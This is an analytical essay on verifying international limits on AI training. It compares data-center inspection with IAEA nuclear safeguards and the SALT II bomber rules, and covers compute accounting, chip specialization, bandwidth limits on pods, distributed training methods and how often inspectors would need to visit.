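AI accelerators can also do other work. Shavit pointed out that scientists use them for tasks such as climate modeling, and saw no straightforward way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing an unrelated calculation. Shavit concluded that, until someone found a way, an agreement would have to exempt some chips from monitoring, and inspectors could vouch only for the chips that the owner let them monitor. This is a serious gap because an operator could claim that a secret training run was climate modeling.

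### Sorting the work by its records

If inspectors cannot tell a cluster's purpose from its machines or from the type of computation, they have to find out what each job was for. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to do this in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to slow down by moving computing away from research that makes models more capable. Companies would publish how they had used their chips regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check each report.

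Under the proposal, a company would log all its computing in GPU-hours, along with the type of GPU, the time, and other details that depend on the type of work. The amount of text a model handles is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Type of work | Example | What else the company would record |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Training a new model | The person responsible, the code and data, and any jobs or agents that the work started |
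| External inference | Answering a customer | The customer's account, the model, the number of tokens, the text itself, and whether the company later trains on it |
| Internal inference | Running a coding agent for the company's own staff | The same details, and any AI research jobs that the model launched |
| Monitoring | Checking conversations for misuse | The person responsible, the model, the number of tokens, the text, and the work being checked |

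The company would not record the text for customers whose agreements bar it from keeping their data. Auditors would then know how much computing those customers used but could not read the text to find out what it was for.

Most of these details are about people, data and intentions, which an inspector could not learn by examining a GPU. Even with a complete log, the company would still have to sort the work by whether it improved AI capabilities, using a combination of AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also made models safer, but they acknowledge that it is "hard to give a crisp definition". For example, one coding agent might build a safety test while another speeds up a training program. Both tasks are internal inference, and the agents could be using the same model on the same server.

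The proposal includes a hypothetical example of a company before and after slowing down. Work on capabilities falls from 66% of the company's computing to 20%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If the company had a million accelerators of equal power, 460,000 would stop being used for capabilities work. The plan is practical only because a company can make such a change without rebuilding its data centers, but for the same reason the company could also reverse it.

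Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to write a workable definition. They concluded that the boundaries were too fuzzy to identify exactly which activities would improve capabilities, so they preferred to count too many rather than too few. They noted that a rule could count everything an AI company does. This would resemble the 1946 plan to ban national enrichment plants outright. Such a rule would be easy to apply and hard to evade, but a company under a strict limit would have little computing power left for safety research or customers.

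The accuracy of these accounts also limits which rules they could support. Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version of their system too easily, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% despite attempts to cheat. If that means 6% of all chip-hours, the operator of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators could hide about 53 million chip-hours a year. The training run of 10²⁵ operations in the earlier example took 6.9 million chip-hours, so the operator could hide seven such runs a year. An auditor could still detect a fall in capabilities work from 66% to 20%, but could not enforce a cap on individual runs of that size.

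An auditor would also have to confirm that the log was complete. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides verification into two checks. One is that the computing visible to auditors matches the company's account, which depends on knowing what jobs actually did. The other is that no computing is hidden from them, which depends on finding every chip.

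Researchers who are more optimistic about verification also start from the software. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) found that much of the problem, whatever the rule, is identifying the models, data and code that a company used. They describe six possible sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. None of these depends on recognizing a cluster's purpose from its appearance. They think states could eventually trust such a system, but that cheats could probably get around the chip features and monitoring devices until research progresses substantially.

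### What a finished job leaves behind

Running a program leaves no residue on an accelerator comparable to the uranium dust in an enrichment plant. The chip holds its working data as electric charge in memory cells, and the next job overwrites it. When the chip loses power, the charge leaks away, usually within seconds. The circuits that did the arithmetic look the same afterward. Chips wear out, but the wear depends on heat and hours of use, and an inspector could not use it to identify the program that ran.

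The closest thing to enriched uranium in a data center is the trained model, since an operator cannot train a model without having its weights somewhere. An inspector who obtained the weights could test what the model can do. But the weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. They would fit on a handheld storage drive, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in under three minutes. Once the operator has moved the weights and erased the local copies, the chips that produced them hold no trace of them.

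A careless operator might leave old checkpoints, error messages or a list of jobs in the storage system. These records could be very informative and, unlike most uranium particles, may show when the work took place. But the operator controls the software that writes them, so he can turn off logging or alter and erase the records. Records held by others, such as the electricity company's meter readings, are harder for him to change. But meter readings would show only that a site had been busy all month, not whether it had been training a model or serving customers.

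Shavit's solution was to make the chips keep evidence. Firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would interrupt the work at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory. If the times were predictable, the operator could swap in a harmless model just before each copy. The firmware would then calculate the copy's hash, a short string of digits that is practically impossible to match with different data. The chip would keep the hash, and the operator would keep the full copy and a record of the training. An inspector could later read the hash from the chip and ask the operator to show what training had produced those weights.

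Like uranium particles, these hashes would be difficult to remove completely. Shavit assumed that each chip would save one about every ten days, so 10,000 chips training a model for 30 days would save about 30,000. A single hash that the operator could not explain would be enough to expose him. Shavit expected that a determined owner could defeat a chip's protections, but thought inspectors would usually find physical damage if he did.

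The firmware would have to know which part of the memory held the weights, which varies from one program to another. It would also need security features that many existing chips lacked. By 2023 companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and Shavit warned that governments might be unable to upgrade many of the older ones, or even find them.

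## Whether the hardware still favors one use

When Shavit made the case for software in 2023, companies mostly trained and served models on the same kinds of GPU. Chipmakers have since announced separate chips for the two jobs. A company that knows how it will use a site can also save money by choosing network, storage and power equipment to match. If the hardware at training and serving sites differs enough, an inspector could learn something about a data center's purpose from it.

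### What a training site needs

The biggest difference is in the network between racks. In a common form of training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. At each step, every group calculates an adjustment to every parameter, and the groups average their adjustments before starting the next step. Tens of thousands of chips may have to synchronize this way. TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* quotes Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, as saying that "if any one chip fails, computation stops." By contrast, servers that answer different customers need to exchange almost no data.

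Suppose a company is training a model with a trillion parameters, and its software stores each adjustment to a parameter in two bytes. A full set of adjustments is then 2 terabytes (16 trillion bits), as large as the model's weights, and takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If the chips need 6 seconds to calculate a step and then sit idle until the transfer finishes, training takes about 28 times as long as it would with an instant connection.

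An answer to a customer is tiny by comparison. Each token takes 17 bits, which is enough to number every entry in a vocabulary of 128,000, so a thousand-token answer takes 17,000 bits. The same link could carry nearly six million such answers a second.

Training clusters avoid the delay by giving every chip its own fast connection. xpu.pub's *Google TPUv8* gives the speed of this connection as 400 gigabits a second for Google's new training chip, the TPU 8t. At that speed, 128 of these chips sharing the work would send the 2 terabytes in about a third of a second.

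A network this fast across thousands of chips is good evidence that the owner planned to train large models, because such networks are expensive and rarely needed for serving customers. But the site can also serve customers without any changes. An inspector learns more from a slow network, because the owner would have to install a faster network to train a large model there efficiently by the usual methods.

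The other differences are weaker clues:

- **Memory per chip.** Chips for serving often have more memory, to hold long conversations. But they can use it for training too. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a trillion-parameter model takes at least 16 terabytes, which would fit on 75 of Google's training chips or 56 of its serving chips.
- **Storage.** A training site needs fast storage for data and checkpoints, and Google has built a system that can feed its training chips from datasets of a hundred petabytes. Video takes up that much space, but text does not. Ten trillion tokens at 17 bits each come to about 21 terabytes, which a serving site could easily store.
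- **Distance from users.** Companies can put training sites wherever land and electricity are cheap. They can serve customers from the same places, because light takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through fiber and back, while a chatbot takes seconds to write an answer.
- **Power smoothing.** Chips in a large training run calculate and wait at the same moments. If 100,000 accelerators drawing one kilowatt each fell to half power together, demand would drop by 50 megawatts and then jump back. Customers' requests arrive at different times, so their effects mostly cancel out. Banks of batteries or capacitors to absorb the swings therefore suggest training, but many sites have batteries for backup power. An operator can also smooth demand with software, by making idle chips do pointless calculations.
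- **Cooling.** This is hardly a clue at all. Google uses the same liquid cooling technology for its training and serving chips, according to Vahdat, in *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

An observer can see even less from above. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize cooling towers, substations and rows of backup generators in satellite pictures, but notes that they cannot show the chips indoors. A company might install fewer generators at a site used only for training, because a training run can restart from a checkpoint after a power cut. A small number of generators would be a hint at most, since the company might instead trust the local grid.

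### Chips for one job

Google announced two chips in April 2026, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for serving. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give these specifications:

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | Large-scale training | Serving and reasoning |
| Main memory | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed of main memory | 6.5 TB a second | 8.6 TB a second |
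| Fast memory on the chip itself | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Peak speed in 4-bit arithmetic | 12.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second | 10.1 × 10¹⁵ operations a second |
| Chips in one closely linked group | 9,600 | Up to 1,152 |

The two systems are also wired differently. Google connects TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so each chip exchanges data mainly with its neighbors. In a grid of 1,024 chips, a message may need 16 hops to reach the farthest one. Google connects TPU 8i chips with more shortcuts, which reduces the maximum to seven hops. The shorter paths suit models that send each token to whichever chips hold the part it needs. An inspector could tell the systems apart by the chips' model numbers, the size of the groups and the cable layout.

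An inspector still could not conclude that a hall of TPU 8i chips only serves customers. Vahdat writes that "both chips can run various workloads", although each is more efficient at its intended use. The TPU 8i's peak arithmetic speed is 80% of the training chip's. Even at a tenth of their peak speed, which allows for the slower, more precise arithmetic that training usually needs, 1,024 TPU 8i chips would reach the earlier example's cap of 10²⁵ operations in about 112 days. Google can put this many active chips in a single group.

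Google's labels for its chips have begun to overlap. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8i as a chip for inference and reinforcement learning, which is a form of training. It also lists a newer system, the TPU 8tx, for confidential inference and small-scale training. Google promoted its previous chip, Ironwood, for an "age of inference", but the same page also recommends it for large-scale training. Google Cloud also quotes a customer, Essential AI, that uses Ironwood to build frontier models.

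The Chinese company Huawei divides the work differently, using one chip for both training and part of inference. A model answering a question first reads the whole prompt at once, in the prefill stage, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, in the decode stage, which depends more on fast memory. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, announced the Ascend 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems and the Ascend 950DT for decode and training. Both contain the same piece of processing silicon, but Huawei packages it with different memory. An inspector who found the 950DT would not know whether its owner was training models or serving them. Huawei planned to link up to 8,192 of these chips in one machine and advertised the machine's speed at both jobs, 4.91 million tokens a second in training and 19.6 million in inference.

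The Groq 3 LPX, which Nvidia has announced, is closer to a single-purpose machine. It is a rack of 256 inference chips based on technology licensed from the startup Groq. According to Nvidia, each chip has 500 megabytes of very fast memory, so a rack has only 128 gigabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would fill the fast memory of 16 racks, and training the model would need at least 125 racks' worth. Each rack has another 12 terabytes of slower memory, but using it would give up the speed that buyers are paying for. A hall with only these racks would therefore be poorly suited to training a large model.

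However, customers are unlikely to build such a hall. Nvidia designed the rack to work beside its Vera Rubin racks, which contain 72 general-purpose GPUs, and the two kinds of chip share the work of producing each token. CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reports that Nvidia planned to release both in the second half of 2026. An inspector who found them together would have good evidence that the owner wanted to serve customers quickly, but the GPUs could still train models, and the inference racks could generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning.

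Google is unusual in designing its own training chip. According to ServeTheHome's *Google’s TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), other large cloud companies have concentrated on inference chips and rely on commodity hardware for training. That hardware can also run inference for customers.

Specialization is therefore bringing back some physical evidence, but that evidence shows what a site could do efficiently and only indirectly what it is doing. An inspector who finds only inference chips with little memory can reasonably doubt that anyone is training a large model there, but if she finds training chips or ordinary GPUs, she learns little about their current use. The owner's motives also matter, because a company competing on price would avoid training on chips that did it half as efficiently, while a government hiding a training run might use twice as many.

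### Limiting the links

Governments could require different hardware rather than rely on companies to choose it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose dividing the chips in a serving hall into pods of 128. Chips within a pod would keep their fast links, so they could run a large model together, but links between pods would be too slow for training across pods to be practical. They adapted the idea from an earlier proposal for chips that could connect only to a fixed set of others.

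To choose a limit on data transfer, Scher and Thiergart used figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in steps of about 6.2 seconds. A pod helping to train this model in the ordinary way would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. A pod only serving customers would need about 85 kilobytes a second for incoming text, roughly 1.5 million times less. They therefore suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second in each direction. Inspectors could check the cables and switches on visits and watch them with cameras, without seeing the company's models, code or data.

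At that speed, sending once the 2 terabytes in the trillion-parameter example would take about 185 days. A pod could train a model by itself, but slowly. If 128 of Google's serving chips each sustained a tenth of their peak speed, they would take about two and a half years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

The limit would also cause problems for honest operators. Loading the Llama model into a pod over the slow link would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let a switch open a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The link might also be too slow for pictures and video. Inspectors might have to require a metal enclosure around each pod to stop an operator from connecting pods by radio.

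### Training with less communication

The proposal works only if training needs far more communication between chips than serving does, and researchers have been reducing that need for years. In 2023, Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which several groups of chips each train their own copy of a model for many steps, often hundreds, without exchanging anything with the other groups. Each group then sends the total change in its weights, the software combines the changes into one update, and all the groups continue from the new weights. If they train for 500 steps at a time, the groups communicate 500 times less often than if they did so after every step.

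The groups can also send less each time. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated DiLoCo over 1,000 kilometers of fiber. On a small task, sending 5 bits per value instead of the common 16 worked nearly as well as a perfect link. In one run with a 70-million-parameter language model, 1 bit was enough early in training. On the small task, the link could also miss 2% of the exchanges with little harm, whereas engineers design long-distance links to work 99.999% of the time. Reddy did not measure what a language model needs late in training, when small errors may matter more.

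These savings make a large difference to the trillion-parameter example. The table shows how long it would take to send one update:

| Link speed | 16 bits per value | 5 bits per value | 1 bit per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 160 seconds | 50 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 14 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 58 days | 12 days |

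If each step takes 6 seconds, 500 steps take 50 minutes. Sending an update of 5 bits per parameter over a 100-gigabit link would add less than 2% to that. If these results hold for larger models, training a large model no longer requires a fast network between every rack. A limit of 1 megabit a second would still be a serious obstacle, because sending even 1 bit per parameter would take 12 days.

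Scher and Thiergart had allowed for such methods. They assumed groups could communicate 100 times less often and send 100 times less data, then set the limit roughly 100 times lower again. Tests on slow links also suggest that training gets worse before communication becomes negligible. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a clear trade-off between keeping the chips busy and getting a good model in experiments at 100 and 200 megabits a second, at least 100 times the proposed limit.

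The occasional fast connection may be a bigger weakness than the slow one. An operator could train separate copies of a model for 48 hours, or 28,800 steps of 6 seconds, and exchange updates when the switch opened. The resulting model would probably be worse. Scher and Thiergart cite a test on a model with 1.1 billion parameters in which exchanging updates every 500 steps already gave worse results than every 125. Governments could avoid relying on this loss of quality by allowing fast traffic only into a pod, so that operators could still load models but could not send updates out quickly. Otherwise, inspectors would need something like a network tap to check what passed through.

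Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the limit would not stop the inference in reinforcement learning. At 1 megabit a second, a pod could receive a compressed update of 4 gigabytes, similar in size to those for Composer 2, in about nine hours. It could then spend the rest of the day generating attempts and sending the text to another site for training. The delay in updates might make training less efficient, but the traffic would stay within the rules.

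The pod size would also need regular revision. Scher and Thiergart based their pod size on Nvidia's H100, which commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory. A pod of 128 would have about 10 terabytes, too little to train a trillion-parameter model by the usual method. The same number of TPU 8i chips would have about 37 terabytes, which is enough.

### Several sites, one model

Training that needs little communication can also span several buildings, so an inspector might visit a modest data center without realizing that it is part of a much larger training run. Google says it can train one model on more than a million TPU 8t chips. A single one of its networks links about 134,000 of them, so a run of that size would need at least eight networks.

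Developers have good reasons to spread out training even if they have nothing to hide. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a system in which groups of chips train at their own pace. A central program combines their work without waiting for every group, so a broken chip delays only its own group. Google DeepMind simulated hardware failures on 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip failed about once a year. The system did useful work only 40% of the time with a single group, even when that group could continue with fewer chips after a failure, compared with 86% with 16 groups. In real experiments on the order of a thousand chips, the method produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. This is strong evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it would work as well on a million chips.

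In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that training across many sites will become nearly as efficient as training at one. They conclude that inspectors would then have to check small data centers as well as large ones. This weakens any rule based on the size of a site more than the limit on pods, because each site in such a run would normally still contain hundreds or thousands of closely linked chips, whereas a pod has 128.

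### Bombers with visible differences

Arms-control negotiators have required visible differences before. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union used some Myasishchev aircraft as bombers and others as aerial refueling tankers. If the tankers could easily carry bombs, the United States would want to count them too.

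The treaty counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences", which were visible features showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The lack of a bomb bay might qualify, but a different paint color would not. Each country had to be able to check the differences with its own satellites and other means, without entering the other's bases. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 Myasishchev tankers such differences within six months of the treaty taking effect.

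Negotiators made exceptions to this standard. Existing heavy bombers that were not equipped to carry long-range cruise missiles only had to look different from those that were, even if the difference did not affect what they could carry. The treaty also exempted the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft related to a Soviet bomber, by declaring it a separate type. Neither country ratified the treaty, so its deadline for the tankers never took legal effect, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both countries honored the treaty's terms until 1986.

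A similar rule for AI would treat every hall with enough accelerators as a training site unless its owner had made it unsuitable for training. Slow links between pods would be a functional difference, because they would directly hinder a large training run. Using chips sold for inference would be closer to a difference in appearance if the chips could also train, as the TPU 8i can. Inspectors would only have to look for prohibited equipment, such as fast links in a hall declared for serving, as they would have under the 1946 plan for enrichment plants.

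Data centers are less suited to this approach than bombers. A satellite can photograph an aircraft on a runway, but inspectors or cameras have to be inside a building to see its cables. Rebuilding a tanker as a bomber also takes substantial work, whereas a technician can plug in a cable in minutes. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that a government could easily reverse their limit if it decided to leave the agreement. Manufacturers could make the limit harder to reverse by building it into the chips, but that would not affect chips that companies already own.

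## Whether inspectors can look often enough

An inspector who finds only slow links in a serving hall in March learns little about April, since a technician could install faster ones the next day. How often inspectors need to return depends on how fast an owner can break the rules and how long the evidence lasts. For nuclear material, the IAEA has estimated how fast a state could misuse it and scheduled inspections based on that estimate.

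### How the IAEA schedules its visits

The agency considers two ways a state could divert material. In an abrupt diversion, the state takes a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb, at once. In a protracted diversion, it takes small amounts that add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period, typically a year. Inspectors look for protracted diversion when they draw up the material balance. For abrupt diversion, the 2001 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary sets timeliness goals, which are target times for detection. The table compares these goals with the agency's conversion times, the time needed to turn each material into finished bomb parts.

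| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused fuel, chemical compounds or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in fuel that has been in a reactor | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 3–12 months | 1 year |

How often inspectors must visit depends on how quickly they aim to detect missing material. To notice within a month that a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing from a store, they have to check the store about once a month. They can check used fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year.

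The IAEA's principle is that detection should take about as long as conversion. Where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities, it may allow more time for detection. The 2022 edition keeps the same conversion times but describes plans for individual states, which can require a certain probability of detecting a loss within a given period.

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, Cochran (2005) argued that this schedule was too slow. He estimated that American workers made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which supports the estimate of 7–10 days but makes a goal of one month hard to understand. A state could finish its bomb parts about three weeks before the agency expected to notice anything. Inspectors visited even less often than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and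 member countries resisted. Cochran also thought a month was too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state.

Enrichment plants can change use faster than the table suggests. A centrifuge plant typically needs only hours to return to full production after its operator reconfigures it, according to a review by Marvin Miller that Cochran quotes. A plant that supplies one large power reactor does about 125,000 SWU a year. If its operator could reconnect the whole plant to enrich 4.5% uranium to 90%, the plant would do the 1,700 SWU needed for one bomb in about five days. Inspectors were visiting such plants monthly when Miller wrote, so an operator could have started after one visit and finished before the next.

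He would still have had trouble hiding it. The work would use up about 600 kilograms of 4.5% uranium, which would be missing from the plant's accounts unless he had a secret supply, and it would probably leave particles of highly enriched uranium in the cascade hall. An inspector who arrived three weeks late could find both signs, so longer gaps between visits to a nuclear plant mostly delay detection.

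Inspectors also need access to keep to the schedule. The IAEA aims to detect any diversion of material like Iran's uranium enriched up to 60% within one month, but it has been unable to account for that uranium for almost eighteen months.

### How long a training run takes

A data center has no stock of material to convert, so the nearest equivalent to conversion time is the time its owner would need to complete a prohibited training run.

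The cluster of 100,000 accelerators in the earlier example performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would reach that rate if each chip had a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100, and averaged 40% of that peak because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. The cluster performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day and reaches 10²⁶ in about 29 days.

Many of the leading models of 2026 took no more computing than that. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including the reinforcement learning that follows the main run. Another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, so its largest ones could have used more. The largest run known to Epoch AI produced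 xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the example cluster about 145 days. Companies publish few such figures, so other runs may have been larger.

The biggest sites are much faster than the example. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it would reach 10²⁶ operations in just under two days and could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days. A real run would take longer, because chips work less efficiently when one model is spread over so many of them.

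Inspectors therefore have less and less time to catch a run of any fixed size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that by December 2025 a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size in a month. The same site could also spread one such run over the original three months, using about a seventieth of its capacity.

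### The odds of arriving during a run

If a run lasts d days, an inspector who visits on a random day of the year has a d/365 chance of arriving while it is under way. The chance that she misses it is 1 − d/365. If she makes k visits on independently chosen days, the chance that at least one falls within the run is:

1 − (1 − d/365)ᵏ

For a 29-day run and 12 visits a year, this chance is 1 − (0.921)¹², or about 63%. The table gives the chance for runs of other sizes at the same visit rate.

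| Size of run (operations) | Days on 100,000 accelerators | Chance of a visit during the run | Days on a site the size of Colossus 2 | Chance of a visit during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2.9 | 9% | 0.2 | 0.6% |
| 10²⁶ | 29 | 63% | 1.9 | 6% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145 | 99.8% | 10 | 27% |
| 10²⁷ | 289 | Over 99.9% | 19 | 48% |

When the IAEA decides how many items to measure, it counts a 90% chance of detection as high and a 20% chance as low. An inspector would need 28 random visits a year to have a 90% chance of arriving during the 29-day run. An inspector who came every four weeks would always arrive during the run and would need only 13 or 14 visits a year, but the operator would know when to expect them.

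Those visits are all to one site, but a treaty would cover many. Wasil and colleagues mention New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia that provided for 18 inspections a year, as a possible model for data centers. If inspectors made 18 visits a year, each to one of ten data centers chosen at random, they would have about a 13% chance of visiting the site of a 29-day run while it was under way.

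### Recognizing and stopping a run

The 63% is only the chance that an inspector is in the building during the run, and she also has to recognize it. If she had a one in ten chance of recognizing it on each visit, her overall chance of detecting the run would fall to about 9%. More visits would not help if she could not recognize it at all.

An inspector enforcing a pause on all training would only have to find some training, but one enforcing a cap on the size of a run would have to pick out one large run among many permitted ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing that year roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of its research computing had gone to experiments rather than the final training of models.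 If half of the 2025 capacity were used for research for a year at 40% of peak speed, it would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations. A prohibited run of 10²⁶ operations would be less than 1% of that.

The operator can also pause the training run when inspectors arrive. He can switch the chips to serving customers, as DeepSeek says it did every day, and resume training after the inspectors leave. If inspectors made 12 random visits a year, about one would fall during a 29-day run. If they stayed for four days, the longest they may spend at a Schedule 2 chemical site, the operator would lose about four days of training, but the chips could still earn money during the visit.

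Surprise inspections are less useful in a data center than in an enrichment plant. At Fordow, Iran could get as little as two hours' notice, which is too short to clean uranium particles out of the pipes. A data center operator could easily stop one program and start another in that time. Inspectors who arrive after a run has ended are no better off, because the chips keep no trace of finished work. Missing a visit usually delays detection at a nuclear plant, but at a data center it may mean that inspectors never learn of the run.

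### Continuous monitoring or occasional visits

Monitoring of data centers may therefore have to be continuous. Wasil and colleagues list having inspectors present at all times as one option, and point out that START I, an earlier nuclear treaty, provided for continuous monitoring of certain facilities. But even a permanent inspector cannot see what the chips are calculating. Continuous sensors, a log inside each chip, or something similar would have to record the work as it happens. Wasil and colleagues think inspections would probably need chips with activity logs to detect unauthorized training.

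Baker proposes building the verification mechanism into the chips and using inspections to check that it is present and intact. If tampering left permanent damage, an inspector could find it months later, as she could find a broken seal in a nuclear plant. Inspections could then be far apart, provided that the operator could not repair or replace the mechanism between visits and that someone read its records often enough to act on them.

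However, large training runs may last long enough for inspectors to find them without continuous monitoring. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training frontier language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are a poor use of money, because a developer who started later with better chips and methods would get a better result. It expected frontier runs to reach that limit around 2027. A run of several months would give inspectors many chances to visit and staff more time to report it. It would also occupy a lot of equipment, as an Epoch AI researcher told Transformer in 2025 that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 GPUs.

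This argument works better for the largest runs than for a fixed cap. Developers have used bigger clusters mainly to train bigger models, so their runs have stayed long. But a government hiding a run of 10²⁶ operations could use an entire large site and finish in days. The trend comes from 38 models whose developers had no reason to finish before an inspection. A monthly visit is almost certain to fall within a five-month run, but that is of little use if the operator can pause the work for each visit.

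A long run helps inspectors once a continuous record exists. If they read the record every month, they could discover a 145-day run with nearly four months left, and governments could try to stop it. They would discover a two-day run only after the model was finished. There is therefore a stronger case for continuous recording than for relying on visits. The length of the run mainly affects how quickly somebody has to read the record.

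A trial could test this judgment. An operator would hide a large run in a working cluster, pausing it whenever inspectors came, and the inspectors would try to find it using only what they could see and the records they could request. If they usually succeeded, occasional visits might be enough to detect long runs, but if they failed even when they arrived during the run, more visits would not help.

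Whether inspectors can look often enough also depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. backslashN worried that if frontier models take no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, clusters too small for anyone to monitor could soon produce them. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators would need about 289 days, slightly more than Epoch AI's nine-month limit. Inspectors could visit many times during that run, but only if they knew about the cluster. If better methods cut the requirement to 10²⁵, the same cluster would need only 29 days, and a site the size of Colossus 2 could finish in under five hours.

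Finally, negotiators would need to know how long governments have to respond after a training run ends. The IAEA could base its inspection schedule on the time it takes to make metal bomb parts. A trained model needs no comparable manufacturing step, and its owner can copy it to another country in minutes, so if inspectors detect the run only after it ends, it may be too late to contain the model.

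## Whether instruments can read what the chips are doing

An inspector who visits once a month needs a record of what the chips did between visits. Engineers have proposed sensors that measure the chips' electricity use, devices that copy their network traffic, and mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. These engineers accept that a data center's purpose depends on its software. But chips draw power and exchange data whenever they run software, so an inspector may be able to check the operator's declaration against measurements.

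### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues developed a detailed version of this view from a literature review and interviews with 18 experts. They divide verification into four checks:

- The operator's models and their outputs came about as declared.
- The declared models, data and code follow the rules.
- The declared work accounts for everything that known data centers did.
- Nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

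Instruments in a known data center can help with the first three checks, but finding a hidden site requires other evidence. Baker and colleagues therefore combine three technical layers with three that depend on people.

| Layer | How it would work | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Gives the most detailed view of the work | Hard to secure, and owners may have to replace older chips |
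| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, and inspectors look for conflicts with the declaration | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how much work the chips did, and trusted chips rerun some of it | Engineers could add them to existing chips | Needs separate trusted clusters and further research |
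| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | A country may be able to do it alone | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

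Baker and colleagues think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a country using several could tolerate a failure in one. They limit this claim to work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Read literally, this limit excludes the fastest runs on the largest sites, such as a run of 10²⁶ operations that would take two days at a site the size of Colossus 2.

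### Why training and inference have different rhythms

A training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run examples through the model to get its outputs. In the backward pass, they work back through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In the update, they read the parameters from memory, adjust them and write them back. This involves little arithmetic, so the processors mostly wait for memory and the chip draws less power. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times, and the chip's power draw rises and falls with each repetition.

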